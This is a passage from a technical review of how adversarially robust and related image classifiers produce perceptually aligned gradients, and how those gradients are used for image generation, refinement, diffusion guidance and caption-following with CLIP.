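Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, proved that the Fourier transform of the input gradient equals the gradient with respect to the image's wave components. They then measured what share of the squared gradient falls at each frequency. Standard ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle, and standard CIFAR-10 networks mostly to high frequencies. Adversarially trained networks were sensitive mainly to low frequencies on every dataset and architecture they tested.

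One possible reason comes from the two-Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, in which adversarial training reduces the weight on directions in which the data vary little. Natural photographs vary much less in their fine detail than in their broad patterns.

This affects generation because every step of the loop has a fixed length. If a share q of the squared gradient lies in the fine detail, a step of length α changes the fine detail by only α√q. If q is 4%, for example, 60 steps of length 1 can change it by at most 12, or about 8 grey levels per value. The coarse part of each step has a length of 0.98, so over 60 steps the coarse changes can easily use up the generation budget of 40. Skin and fur may therefore lack fine detail even when the animal's outline is clear.

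Smoother filters may contribute to this insensitivity. Chen and colleagues measured the total variation of the networks' filters, which is larger when neighbouring weights differ more. Adversarial training reduced the average from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but raised it slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. Robust ResNet-50s are still biased towards shape and can still be used to generate images, so neither property requires smoother filters.

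How much a robust network depends on coarse detail also varies. When Zhang and Zhu removed the high frequencies from Caltech-256 photographs, a standard network classified 15.8% of them correctly and a robust one 71.1%. When Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all patterns finer than about 11 pixels per cycle from images in 25 ImageNet classes, the standard network scored 54.2% and the robust one 54.3%. Their robust network must still have used a good deal of finer detail in large photographs.

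Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues suggest that the bias towards low frequencies may be why robust gradients look meaningful. It cannot be the whole explanation, because blurred noise contains only low frequencies and doesn't look like anything. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that standard networks trained on photographs of house numbers already have mostly low-frequency gradients. They can produce the same bias in other networks without any attacks, by penalizing the high-frequency share of the gradient during training. Running the generation loop on those networks would test the suggestion directly.

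These experiments mostly used convolutional networks designed more than a decade ago. Architecture affects frequency sensitivity in standard networks. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while InceptionV3 favoured lower ones. The figures for robust AlexNet or ResNet-50 may therefore not apply to robust transformers.

### Zebra stripes and blue sky

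Some textures, such as zebra stripes, have a fairly low frequency. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels make about 11 cycles across a 224-pixel image, and Krishnamachari and colleagues count anything below about 37 cycles as low. Zebra stripes also have strong contrast, so a small attack cannot erase them, and a robust classifier can safely rely on them.

This helps to explain which translations work. In each of the three pairs that Santurkar and colleagues used, such as horses and zebras, the objects have similar shapes and differ mainly in colour or pattern. The loop can keep the photograph's arrangement and change the surfaces, without having to build a coherent object. Turning a horse into a bicycle would be a much harder test because the loop would have to create a new shape.

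The ℓ∞-trained classifier that seemed to associate horses with blue sky failed at translating zebras into horses. The evidence for this association is the appearance of the output. Santurkar and colleagues did not test it by, for example, replacing the sky in horse photographs and measuring the change in class score.

The diagnosis is plausible, though, because robust training does not discourage such a shortcut. An attacker who can shift each pixel by only a few grey levels cannot turn grass into sky, so the sky remains a reliable cue under attack. The sky also covers a large area, so it strongly affects an averaged score. And a horse has no distinctive pattern, such as stripes, that the classifier could use instead.

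Chen and colleagues' feature counts suggest something similar. Robust AlexNet had 40 more sky detectors and 12 more ceiling detectors than standard AlexNet, but 30 fewer dog detectors. The robust network was trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 attacks, so the counts are only tentative evidence about the horse–zebra classifier. Other translation methods also have trouble with backgrounds. Santurkar and colleagues note that generative models trained on the same photographs sometimes change the background instead of the animal.

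Super-resolution has a milder version of this problem. It sharpens the object more than the background, because a region that barely affects the loss has almost no gradient. Zhang and Zhu's saliency maps for robust networks fit this pattern, since they concentrate on the contours of the object. Santurkar and colleagues calculated the reconstruction error only over whole images, so the evidence that the object is sharpened more than the background comes from looking at the images.

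The inpainting objective has no term that penalizes a mismatch between the patch's edges and their surroundings, so any continuity has to come from the classifier. This may be one reason some fills look plainly wrong.

### Do texture-defined classes come out better?

If the classifier only adds up evidence from across the image, classes that people recognise by a repeatable pattern should be easier to generate than classes that depend on how parts fit together. For example, an image of the ImageNet class "jigsaw puzzle" can be filled with interlocking pieces in almost any order, but one of "steel arch bridge", also an ImageNet class, needs one arch, a deck and supports in the right places. The shape bias of robust networks has the opposite effect, because the gradient for a bridge should contain strong contours, while weak high-frequency gradients should make classes that depend on very fine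 texture harder to generate.

The published scores do not show whether these generators render texture better than shape. Santurkar and colleagues report IS and FID for all classes combined, and Kaur and colleagues judged coherence by eye. The translation results suggest that the generators handle colour and pattern better than structure, but these results come from three hand-picked pairs, none of which differs mainly in structure.

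A better test would first rank the ImageNet classes by how accurately a BagNet with 9 × 9 patches identifies them, which measures how well small local patterns alone distinguish each class. People would then rate generated images from each class on two separate questions: whether they recognise the object, and whether its parts form a possible whole. If the additive account is right, the gap between the two ratings should be widest for the classes that the BagNet identifies least accurately.

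## Aligned gradients without adversarial training

Most of the images described so far came from classifiers trained on attacked images. Adversarial training is not necessary for aligned gradients, because several other methods also produce them. It is less clear whether a classifier has to be robust to have aligned gradients, or whether giving it aligned gradients makes it robust.

### Averaging over noise

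Kaur and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over noisy copies of the image. Their base network, an ImageNet ResNet-50, had trained on noisy photographs but never on attacked ones. To move an image towards class t, they estimated the gradient of the average class score:

$$\nabla \hat S_t(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x S_t(x+\eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

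They used N = 20 and σ = 0.5, and took 300 steps of length 0.7 with a generation budget of 40. This required 6,000 gradient calculations per image, 100 times as many as in Santurkar and colleagues' 60-step loop. The resulting images resembled the target class, as they do with an adversarially trained network, whereas an ordinary network only made the photograph grainier.

Increasing the number of noisy copies per step from 20 to 75 made no large difference. Using a single copy gave only slightly less developed images, such as a terrier with fewer ears. Each step draws new noise, so a run of 300 steps with one copy each still averages over 300 samples.

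Following the class score also gave better-looking images than following the cross-entropy loss, but other differences between the runs may have contributed. The gradient estimate is unbiased for the score but biased for the loss, because the loss estimate takes the logarithm of an average over only a few samples. The runs also used different step sizes.

The noise level σ had a larger effect. At 0.25, the loop scattered features of the target class across the picture, and at 1.00 it tended to produce a single object. A likely reason is that noise hides small features more than large ones. Noise with σ = 1.00 still has a standard deviation of 0.125 when averaged over a patch 8 pixels wide, but only 0.016 over a patch 64 pixels wide. A network that classifies very noisy images therefore needs evidence spread over a large area, which may also make it less responsive to several partial objects.

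The ℓ2 radius within which a smoothed classifier's label provably cannot change is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest averaged probabilities and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, R is 0.53. The same probabilities at σ = 1.00 would give 1.06, though in practice more noise also makes the network less accurate. The proof covers averaged probabilities, while the images came from averaged class scores, so it does not apply directly to the function that the loop followed.

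Kaur and colleagues also tried a base network adversarially trained on its smoothed output. This training gives much better guaranteed accuracy, but the images looked about the same, so extra robustness evidently does not always improve them.

### Training on noisy images

Kaur and colleagues trained their base network on noisy images and also averaged over noise when generating images, so either step could explain the results. To test the effect of noisy training alone, Zhu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with random noise of three strengths, then generated images without averaging.

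The objects were hard to recognise at a strength of 8/255. At 16/255, the shape of a ship was visible. At 24/255, cars, birds and ships were all recognisable, though the quality was poor. The three networks had almost the same accuracy on unmodified images.

If these figures are standard deviations, the strongest noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 5.2, about ten times the usual training budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. That fits the energy account, in which noise is a blind attack and has to be larger than a targeted one. The paper's notation could also mean that 24/255 is the variance, in which case the length would be 17. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that training on noise is enough to produce rough images, but they give no accuracy under attack for these networks, so it doesn't show whether the networks were robust.

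### Penalising the size of the gradient

Another option is to add the length of the input gradient to the training loss. This is closely related to adversarial training. For a small ℓ2 budget ε, the worst attack moves straight along the gradient, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y) \approx L(x,y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_2$$

A penalty on the gradient's length therefore approximates adversarial training without computing an attack, and it also brings some robustness.

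Sources disagree on whether penalizing input gradients makes them perceptually aligned. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, write that none of the earlier work on such penalties exhibits perceptually aligned gradients. But they also cite Ross and Doshi-Velez, who used such a penalty, as a source for the phenomenon, and Srinivas and colleagues found that penalties of intermediate strength improved alignment on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 evidence concerns gradient maps rather than generated images. Ross and Doshi-Velez did turn images into other classes, but only images of digits, so it is less certain that a penalty alone is enough to generate colour photographs.

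### Training the gradient directly

All of these methods make a classifier more robust, or try to, and aligned gradients follow. Ganz and colleagues reversed the order. They trained a classifier to have aligned gradients, without attacks or added noise, and then measured its robustness. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x,y) + \lambda\sum_{c}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x S_c(x),\; t_c(x)\big)\Big]$$

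The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In the second, the target t_c(x) gives the direction in which image x should change to look more like class c. The term is zero when the gradient of every class score points exactly along its target. The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so unlike the penalties above, this loss does not penalize large gradients.

Nobody knows the correct target for a photograph, so they tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the image towards a representative r_c of the class, so that t_c(x) = r_c − x:

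- **One image:** the representative is a single training image of the class, the same one for every x.
- **Class mean:** it is the average of all training images of the class.
- **Nearest neighbour:** it is the image closest to x in ℓ2 distance, out of a limited set from the class.

The fourth comes from a diffusion model that can estimate scores both with and without a class label. Subtracting one from the other leaves the gradient of a class probability:

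$$t_c(x) = \nabla\log p(x_\tau\mid c) - \nabla\log p(x_\tau) = \nabla\log p(c\mid x_\tau)$$

Here x_τ is the image with a medium amount of noise. With too little noise the two scores are nearly identical, and with too much the result is unrelated to the image. Ganz and colleagues call these score-based gradients.

They checked alignment by eye, running large targeted attacks on test images. The ordinary networks' images showed no meaningful change, while those of the trained networks gained features of the target class. The loss only constrains gradients at the training images, so this behaviour had generalised to the other images along the path. They then measured accuracy under AutoAttack. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

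| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ2 attack of 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Score-based gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

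Even the crudest target raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 0% to over 40%. The best target came within about five points of adversarial training, but accuracy on unmodified images was about eight points lower. Under a larger ℓ2 attack of 1.0, score-based gradients did better than ℓ2 adversarial training, with 30.43% accuracy compared with 18.81%.

Training with score-based gradients also did better than adversarial training in settings where adversarial training is known to struggle. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it reached 65.96% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.04% for ℓ2 adversarial training. With a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 61.02% and 42.99%. In both cases the adversarially trained network was already weak on unmodified images, so the gaps partly reflect a poor baseline.

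Training was about twice as fast as adversarial training with seven-step attacks, not counting the several hours needed to train the diffusion model. Raising λ made the generated changes more like the target class and also made the networks more robust.

Ganz and colleagues also added their loss to two kinds of adversarial training:

| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ2 attack of 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 |
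|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| + aligned gradients | 85.54% | 61.73% | 23.52% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 83.04% | 57.41% | 43.54% |
| + aligned gradients | 84.59% | 62.66% | 45.78% |

The gains were larger against the norm the network had not trained on (3.89 and 5.25 points) than against the one it had (0.91 and 2.24 points). Each network was trained once with the extra loss and once without, so the gain of 0.91 points could be due to chance.

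### Is the argument circular?

If the targets came from a robust classifier, the experiment would prove little, because the new network might just copy that classifier's robustness. Earlier methods used such targets, and Ganz and colleagues reject those methods for this experiment because they depend indirectly on adversarial training.

Score-based gradients avoid adversarial training but do not fully escape the objection. The target is the gradient of an ideal classifier for noisy images, and such a classifier is already smooth, because it averages over all the clean images x that could lie behind a noisy one:

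$$p(c\mid x_\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(c\mid x)\mid x_\tau\right]$$

Training a classifier to match score-based gradients is therefore partly a way of copying a noise-trained classifier, and training on noise can itself make a classifier more robust. This may explain some of the advantage of score-based gradients over the simpler targets.

The three simpler targets do not have this problem. They use nothing but training images, and the networks still reached 42–47% under ℓ2 attack.

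However, geometry links those targets to robustness. By Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' relation, the combined distance of two images of different classes from the decision boundary is greater when the gradient points more directly from one to the other. A target of r_c − x points from the image to a representative of another class, so the loss trains the gradient almost directly to point this way. In the earlier two-pixel example, with weights (1, a), the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the target is 1/√(1 + a²). The loss is therefore lowest at a = 0, and adversarial training also leads to a = 0.

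Ganz and colleagues tested a similar case, with two classes of points that alternate along a line in a plane. An ordinary network and one trained with nearest-neighbour targets both classified every unmodified test point correctly. Under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.0%, while the network trained with nearest-neighbour targets got 75.5% right.

This is a good explanation of why the method works, and it doesn't involve human perception. The average of all training images of dogs is a blur, and the direction towards it is meaningful mainly because it runs between the classes. To test whether perceptual meaning matters, one could use the same loss with target gradients from an ordinary classifier, which look like noise to a person. If networks trained this way also became more robust, the benefit would come from fixing the gradient's direction, whether or not people find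 that direction meaningful.

### Building the image from many resolutions

It is also possible to leave the network alone and change how the loop applies its gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, write the change to the image as a sum of grids of every size, from a single cell to the full 224 × 224:

$$P = \sum_{r=1}^{224} U_r P_r$$

P_r is an r × r grid of colours, and U_r enlarges it to full size. The loop adjusts all the grids at once. In practice it uses them all, although it could use only the finest one, which can express any image by itself.

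They ran this against seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, lowering the loss for a chosen class over 50 steps and applying random noise and small shifts to the image at each step. The resulting images were recognisable as the target classes. A target that mixed "geyser" and "lakeside" produced scenes that blended the two.

As a check, they asked two chatbots, GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, what eight of the pictures showed, and both answered correctly every time. This is weak evidence that people would recognise the pictures. The paper uses the same technique to build attacks that fool these chatbots, so a chatbot might recognise an image that a person would not.

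Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed the method for CLIP networks, which match images to descriptions. Their loop raises the similarity between the image and a piece of text, averaging the gradient over three of these networks and 32 copies of the image with different noise and shifts. In 100 steps it produces pictures such as a volcanic eruption or Cambridge on a winter night. The method can also fill in missing regions, transfer a style, and roughly reconstruct a photograph from the 512 numbers CLIP uses to summarise it.

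CLIP responds to written words, so the loop tended to write the description into the picture. Fort and Whitaker discouraged this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight. They did the same with "multiple exposure" to prevent several images from being superimposed, a problem much like the overlapping solar dishes. Quality varied between runs, and some CLIP networks worked badly for no obvious reason. The evidence consists of example pictures, with no IS or FID scores to compare with other generators.

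They say that they lack a complete theory of why the grids help, but a short calculation explains part of it. If g is the ordinary input gradient, one gradient step of size α on all the grids changes the image by

$$-\alpha\sum_r U_r U_r^{\top} g$$

For each grid, U_rᵀ sums the gradient over blocks of (224/r)² pixels, and U_r copies each sum to every pixel in its block. This is exact if U_r enlarges by repeating pixels, and approximate if it enlarges more smoothly. A pattern with k cycles across the image is preserved only in grids with at least about 2k cells per side. Each of those grids multiplies the pattern by (224/r)², and for coarse patterns these factors add up to roughly 224²/(2k), so the step amplifies coarser patterns more.

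Suppose the gradient is equally strong at all frequencies, as Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found for attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The step's amplitude is then proportional to 1/k and its power to 1/k², the typical spectrum of natural images. Fort and Whitaker measured this spectrum in a generated picture and took it as a sign that the method finds natural solutions. By this calculation, the grids would also produce it from white noise.

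The image's content still has to come from the network, and the noise and shifts help with this. Fort and Lakshminarayanan added the parts of their method one at a time while generating a picture of Cambridge. Optimising plain pixels gave noise, adding random noise gave a hint of structure, and adding shifts gave recognisable buildings. Adding the grids then gave a complete picture. Averaging the gradient over noisy and shifted copies of an image gives the gradient of a smoothed network, so the gradients used here are closer to those of Kaur and colleagues' classifier than to those of an ordinary one.

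The networks are unchanged, and small attacks still fool them. The experiments therefore show that an ordinary network's gradient contains information that can produce a recognisable image, but that fine detail obscures this information in the raw gradient.

### A defence with aligned gradients

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also built the idea into a classifier. It receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions at once, each with its own noise, shifts and colour changes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, without adversarial training. The classifier combines predictions from several layers using a rule that limits the influence of any single layer.

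On this classifier, 400 gradient steps turned a plain grey square into clear pictures of CIFAR-100 classes such as an apple. A leading adversarially trained network produced only suggestive patterns. In larger edits of real photographs, a pear became two apples when the gradient steps added an edge down the middle, and a white cloud became the snow on a mountain.

They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They interpreted both findings through what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which is that a model will be robust if adversarial attacks on it typically look interpretable to people.

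Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked the published version of the classifier with the same budget and found robust accuracies of about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack had given 62% and 48% for the same networks. (They did not test the larger combination of networks behind the 72%, which was not public.)

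Images made with this classifier's gradients are therefore some of the most recognisable from any CIFAR network, but the classifier has little robustness. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, with the same combination.

The result also weakens the 2018 argument that if a defence's gradients lead to recognisable images, the defence is not merely hiding its gradients from attackers. This classifier's gradients worked for large changes to an image, but standard attacks still failed to find the small changes that fool it.

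Zhang and colleagues displayed the changes made by their stronger attack. Some were interpretable, such as a cat gaining features of a dog, but others were not. The hypothesis could therefore still hold in a stricter form, in which a network is robust if *every* successful attack on it looks interpretable. But checking that would require finding all the successful attacks, which is as hard as measuring robustness directly.

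### Which property implies the other

In principle, robustness and perceptually aligned gradients don't imply each other. A classifier that gives every image the same label with the same scores is perfectly robust, and its gradient is zero. Less trivially, adding the same function to every class score changes no prediction but can make the gradients of the scores look like anything.

The two-pixel example also shows that a classifier can have aligned gradients without being robust. With weights (1, 0), the gradient points exactly from one class to the other. If the boundary moves from the midpoint to 0.99, the gradient stays the same and both images are still classified correctly, but the image at (1, 0) is only 0.01 from the boundary. Alignment depends only on the gradient's direction, so it doesn't reflect this distance. In a deep network, robustness can also fail because the gradient is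 well aligned at an image but different a short distance away.

In trained networks, the step from robustness to alignment has held up fairly well. Adversarial training, smoothing and gradient penalties all improve alignment, up to the point where too much robustness destroys it. (Yin and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L, which was very robust but made its starting photographs worse, is an exception for generation.)

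Inferring robustness from aligned gradients is much less reliable. On CIFAR-10, networks whose gradients add recognisable class features range from nearly 0% to almost 50% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. The energy-based classifier JEM and Aggarwal and colleagues' network with a training budget of 1/255 each had only about 5% robust accuracy. Ganz and colleagues' vision transformers with class-representative targets had visibly better gradients than an ordinary vision transformer, but only about 0.2% robust accuracy.

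These cases do fit a weaker claim, since all three were clearly more robust than ordinary networks under smaller attacks. The vision transformers, for instance, kept 14–15% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, compared with 0.87% for the ordinary vision transformer.

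## Robust gradients inside other image generators

When a robust classifier generates an image on its own, its gradient has to supply everything from the layout to details such as fur, and the result often lacks coherence. GANs and diffusion models already produce coherent scenes, so a classifier combined with one of them only has to correct the image or steer it towards a class or caption. This usually takes a much smaller change.

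### Refining finished images

The simplest combination applies the classifier after the generator has finished. *BIGRoC* (Ganz and Elad, 2021) takes a generated image and its class label, and runs a targeted PGD attack toward that class. Seven ℓ2 steps produce the same image with stronger features of its class. The method needs no access to the generator, so Ganz and Elad could use one robust ResNet-50 for every CIFAR-10 generator and another for every ImageNet generator.

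Worse images need a larger generation budget. For a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator with blurry output, the budget on CIFAR-10 was 12.5 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1), which is an RMS change of about 58 grey levels per value. For a diffusion model on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, the budget was 1.5, which is an RMS change of 1.7 grey levels per value.

| Images | Generator | FID | IS |
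|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Variational autoencoder | 152.0 → 88.7 | 3.05 → 6.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | WGAN-GP | 22.6 → 16.3 | 7.49 → 8.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | BigGAN with data augmentation | 4.37 → 3.95 | 9.48 → 9.61 |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | SNGAN, an older GAN | 62.3 → 40.4 | 13.1 → 71.7 |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | BigGAN-deep | 6.02 → 5.71 | 145.8 → 226.2 |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | Guided diffusion | 2.97 → 2.53 | 141.4 → 169.7 |
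| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | Guided diffusion | 3.94 → 3.63 | 215.8 → 260.0 |

The weakest generators gained the most. For the strong ImageNet generators, IS rose far more than FID fell. Some of that rise may again come from the attack transferring to Inception.

Ganz and Elad also ran the loop with other classifiers. On the 128 × 128 diffusion images, a standard ResNet-50 worsened the FID from 2.97 to 3.19, so robustness mattered there. On WGAN-GP's images, however, a standard classifier lowered the FID from 22.32 to 19.71, while the robust one lowered it to 16.28, so about 43% of the robust one's improvement did not require robustness.

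A third classifier, trained on noisy images but not on adversarially perturbed ones, lowered the diffusion model's FID to 2.77. That is worse than the robust classifier's 2.53, but another table in the paper gives 2.75 for what appears to be the same robust system. If 2.75 is correct, adversarial training barely improved on training with noise alone.

The human test is better evidence that the images improved. People compared 100 diffusion images with their refined versions and gave 1,038 answers. They chose the refined image 56% of the time and the original 19% of the time, and otherwise saw no difference. The refined image got the most votes in 83 of the 100 pairs. But people were asked which image "looks better", not which was more realistic. The method mainly sharpens edges and raises contrast, so an ordinary sharpening filter might have won some of those votes too.

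Some generators do not take a class label, so the robust classifier must assign one to each image. In one sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images, it labelled 36 as deer and only 3 as horses. Ganz and Elad evened out the labels by adding a constant to each class score. The refined sample then had 9 deer and 15 horses, with many of the deer changed into horses. FID and IS both improve when the mix of classes is more even, so part of the gain for such generators can come from changing what the images show.

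Earlier refinement methods adjusted a GAN's random input using its discriminator (the network that detects generated images). On ImageNet, the best of these raised one GAN's IS from 36.8 to 40.2, compared with 44.7 for BIGRoC. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier method scored 9.35 and BIGRoC scored 9.33. These comparisons use only IS, the measure that most favours a classifier-based method.

### Guiding a diffusion model

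Classifier gradients can also enter while the image is still forming. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. At step t, the unfinished image is a mixture of a clean image x₀ and Gaussian noise η:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\eta$$

where a_t rises from 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end. The network predicts a mean μ_t for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds fresh noise of standard deviation σ_t. In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced for their diffusion model in 2021, the gradient of a classifier's log-probability shifts the mean:

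$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_t + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t,t),\;\; \sigma_t^2 I\right)$$

The guidance scale s controls how strongly the classifier steers. The formula follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y) = \nabla\log p(x_t) + \nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and the classifier supplies the second. A larger s makes the images more typical of the class but less varied.

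A classifier trained only on clean photographs would not work here, because the early images are almost pure noise, unlike anything in its training data, and there is no reason to expect its gradients on them to be useful. The correct class probabilities also depend on the amount of noise. A very noisy image could have come from many different photographs, so no class should be very likely, but when the image is nearly finished, one class should be much more likely than the rest. The classifier therefore takes t as an extra input and is trained on images with every level of noise.

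Kawar, Ganz and Elad added attacks to this training in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022). They added a random amount of noise to each photograph, then attacked it with up to seven PGD steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They stopped the attack as soon as the classifier mislabeled the image, because noise combined with a full attack could overwhelm the network early in training. They then used the classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's model on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, computing a gradient at each of 250 sampling steps.

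| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. Guidance accounts for nearly all of the improvement in FID, since making the classifier robust lowered FID by only another 0.12.

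Each classifier in the table used the scale that gave its best FID, 0.5 for the ordinary one and 1 for the robust one. When both used a scale of 1, the robust classifier had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80), which measures image quality, and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53), which measures variety.

On CIFAR-10 the differences were smaller still. The best FID was 7.67 without guidance, 7.62 with an ordinary classifier and 7.58 with a robust one. Kawar and colleagues also tried 15 attack settings at a fixed guidance scale of 0.25, and the FIDs ranged from 7.60 to 7.67. The ordinary classifier scored 7.65 at that scale, so some of the robust classifiers did no better.

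People also preferred the robust version, though less clearly than in the BIGRoC survey. They compared 200 pairs of ImageNet images, each pair generated from the same class and the same random noise, and chose the image that was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest saw no difference. Among those who chose a side, more people preferred the robust version in 61.5% of the pairs and the ordinary one in 31.5%.

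One of Kawar and colleagues' theoretical arguments does not hold. They argue that because attacks depend on gradients, adversarial training rules out adding an arbitrary function g(x) to every class score. But the attack and the guidance both use the gradient of a log-probability, in which g cancels out.

A better argument for robust guidance is that adversarial training penalises tiny ripples in the classifier's output where an attack can exploit them. Such ripples can have steep slopes, so two classifiers can assign nearly the same probabilities and still have very different gradients.

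Kawar and colleagues also interpret their best guidance scale, 1, as agreeing with theory. But by Bayes' rule, a scale of 1 is correct for a diffusion model that isn't given labels. Theirs took the label as an input, so a perfect version would need no guidance.

### Correcting a flow model

Flow models are newer than diffusion models and related to them. A network computes a velocity for each unfinished image, and following these velocities turns noise into a picture without adding fresh noise along the way. The process can therefore also run backwards, from a photograph to something close to noise.

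*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses this reversibility to correct errors. If the flow runs backwards from a real photograph and then forwards again from any point along the way, it should return to the photograph. The unfinished images on these backward paths are therefore good points to continue from. Unfinished images on paths that start from fresh noise differ slightly from these because the trained flow is imperfect.

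The method trains a robust classifier to tell the two kinds of unfinished image apart at each time step, so its classes are not objects such as "dog" and "car". During generation, the classifier takes in the current image, and its gradient moves the image towards the backward kind. The flow then continues from the corrected image. On CIFAR-10, the results for one flow model were:

| Correction | Network evaluations | FID |
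|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4.34 |
| None, adaptive step sizes | 134 | 3.58 |
| Robust classifier, one step | 42 | 3.57 |
| Robust classifier, five steps | 50 | 3.47 |
| Score model, one step | 41 | 3.45 |
| Score model, eleven steps | 51 | 3.37 |

A single robust correction gave about the same FID as running the flow itself with more than three times as many evaluations, so the main gain is speed. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable and additional corrections did not consistently improve the images.

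But a score model trained on the backward images did slightly better than the classifier and needed no adversarial training. Its advantage seems to come mostly from the last time step, where it probably helps by removing leftover noise. At every other step, a single correction by the classifier lowered the FID more than one by the score model. Using both correctors together brought no benefit over using the score model alone.

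The larger experiment, on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, used only the score model, which lowered the FID from 17.99 to 15.53 with two extra evaluations. The evidence for robust correction therefore comes from one small dataset and flow models far smaller than today's leading generators.

### Following a caption

A caption can describe almost anything, whereas class labels are limited to a fixed set of classes. CLIP converts an image and a caption into vectors and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. In principle, the gradient of this cosine shows how to change the pixels to fit the caption better, but with ordinary CLIP the gradient looks like noise.

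Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, fixed this by adversarially fine-tuning CLIP's image network. An attack changes each training image so that it matches its caption less well, and the network learns to match the changed image to the caption anyway. The text network stays frozen, which keeps the meaning of the captions stable. Each change was limited to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 on 224 × 224 images, about one grey level per value. Ganz and Elad kept the limit this small to preserve CLIP's general abilities, relying on Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that weak adversarial training is enough to produce aligned gradients.

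The resulting network can replace CLIP in existing generators. One of these, CLIPDraw, makes a drawing by adjusting a set of curves until CLIP scores the picture as a match for the caption. It normally averages the gradient over many randomly altered views of the drawing, because otherwise it tends to produce pictures that score well but that people cannot recognise.

Ganz and Elad generated 100 drawings from 100 prompts and checked how often another CLIP network matched a drawing to its prompt. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

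| Random views | Network used for checking | Ordinary CLIP | CLIPAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | ConvNeXt | 2% | 19% |
| No | ViT-H/14 | 1% | 32% |
| Yes | ConvNeXt | 31% | 52% |
| Yes | ViT-H/14 | 70% | 72% |

CLIPAG helped most without the random views. With them, the size of its advantage depended heavily on the network used to check the results. Averaging over views already smooths the network, so robust training adds less. In VQGAN+CLIP, another generator, the gradient changes the internal code from which a trained decoder builds the image. CLIPAG raised the average similarity between that generator's images and their captions from 33.4 to 34.3.

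CLIPAG can also change pixels directly, without a generator, though it still relies on random views of the image. On captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this approach had an FID of 42.3, compared with 12.2 for GLIDE, a diffusion model from 2021.

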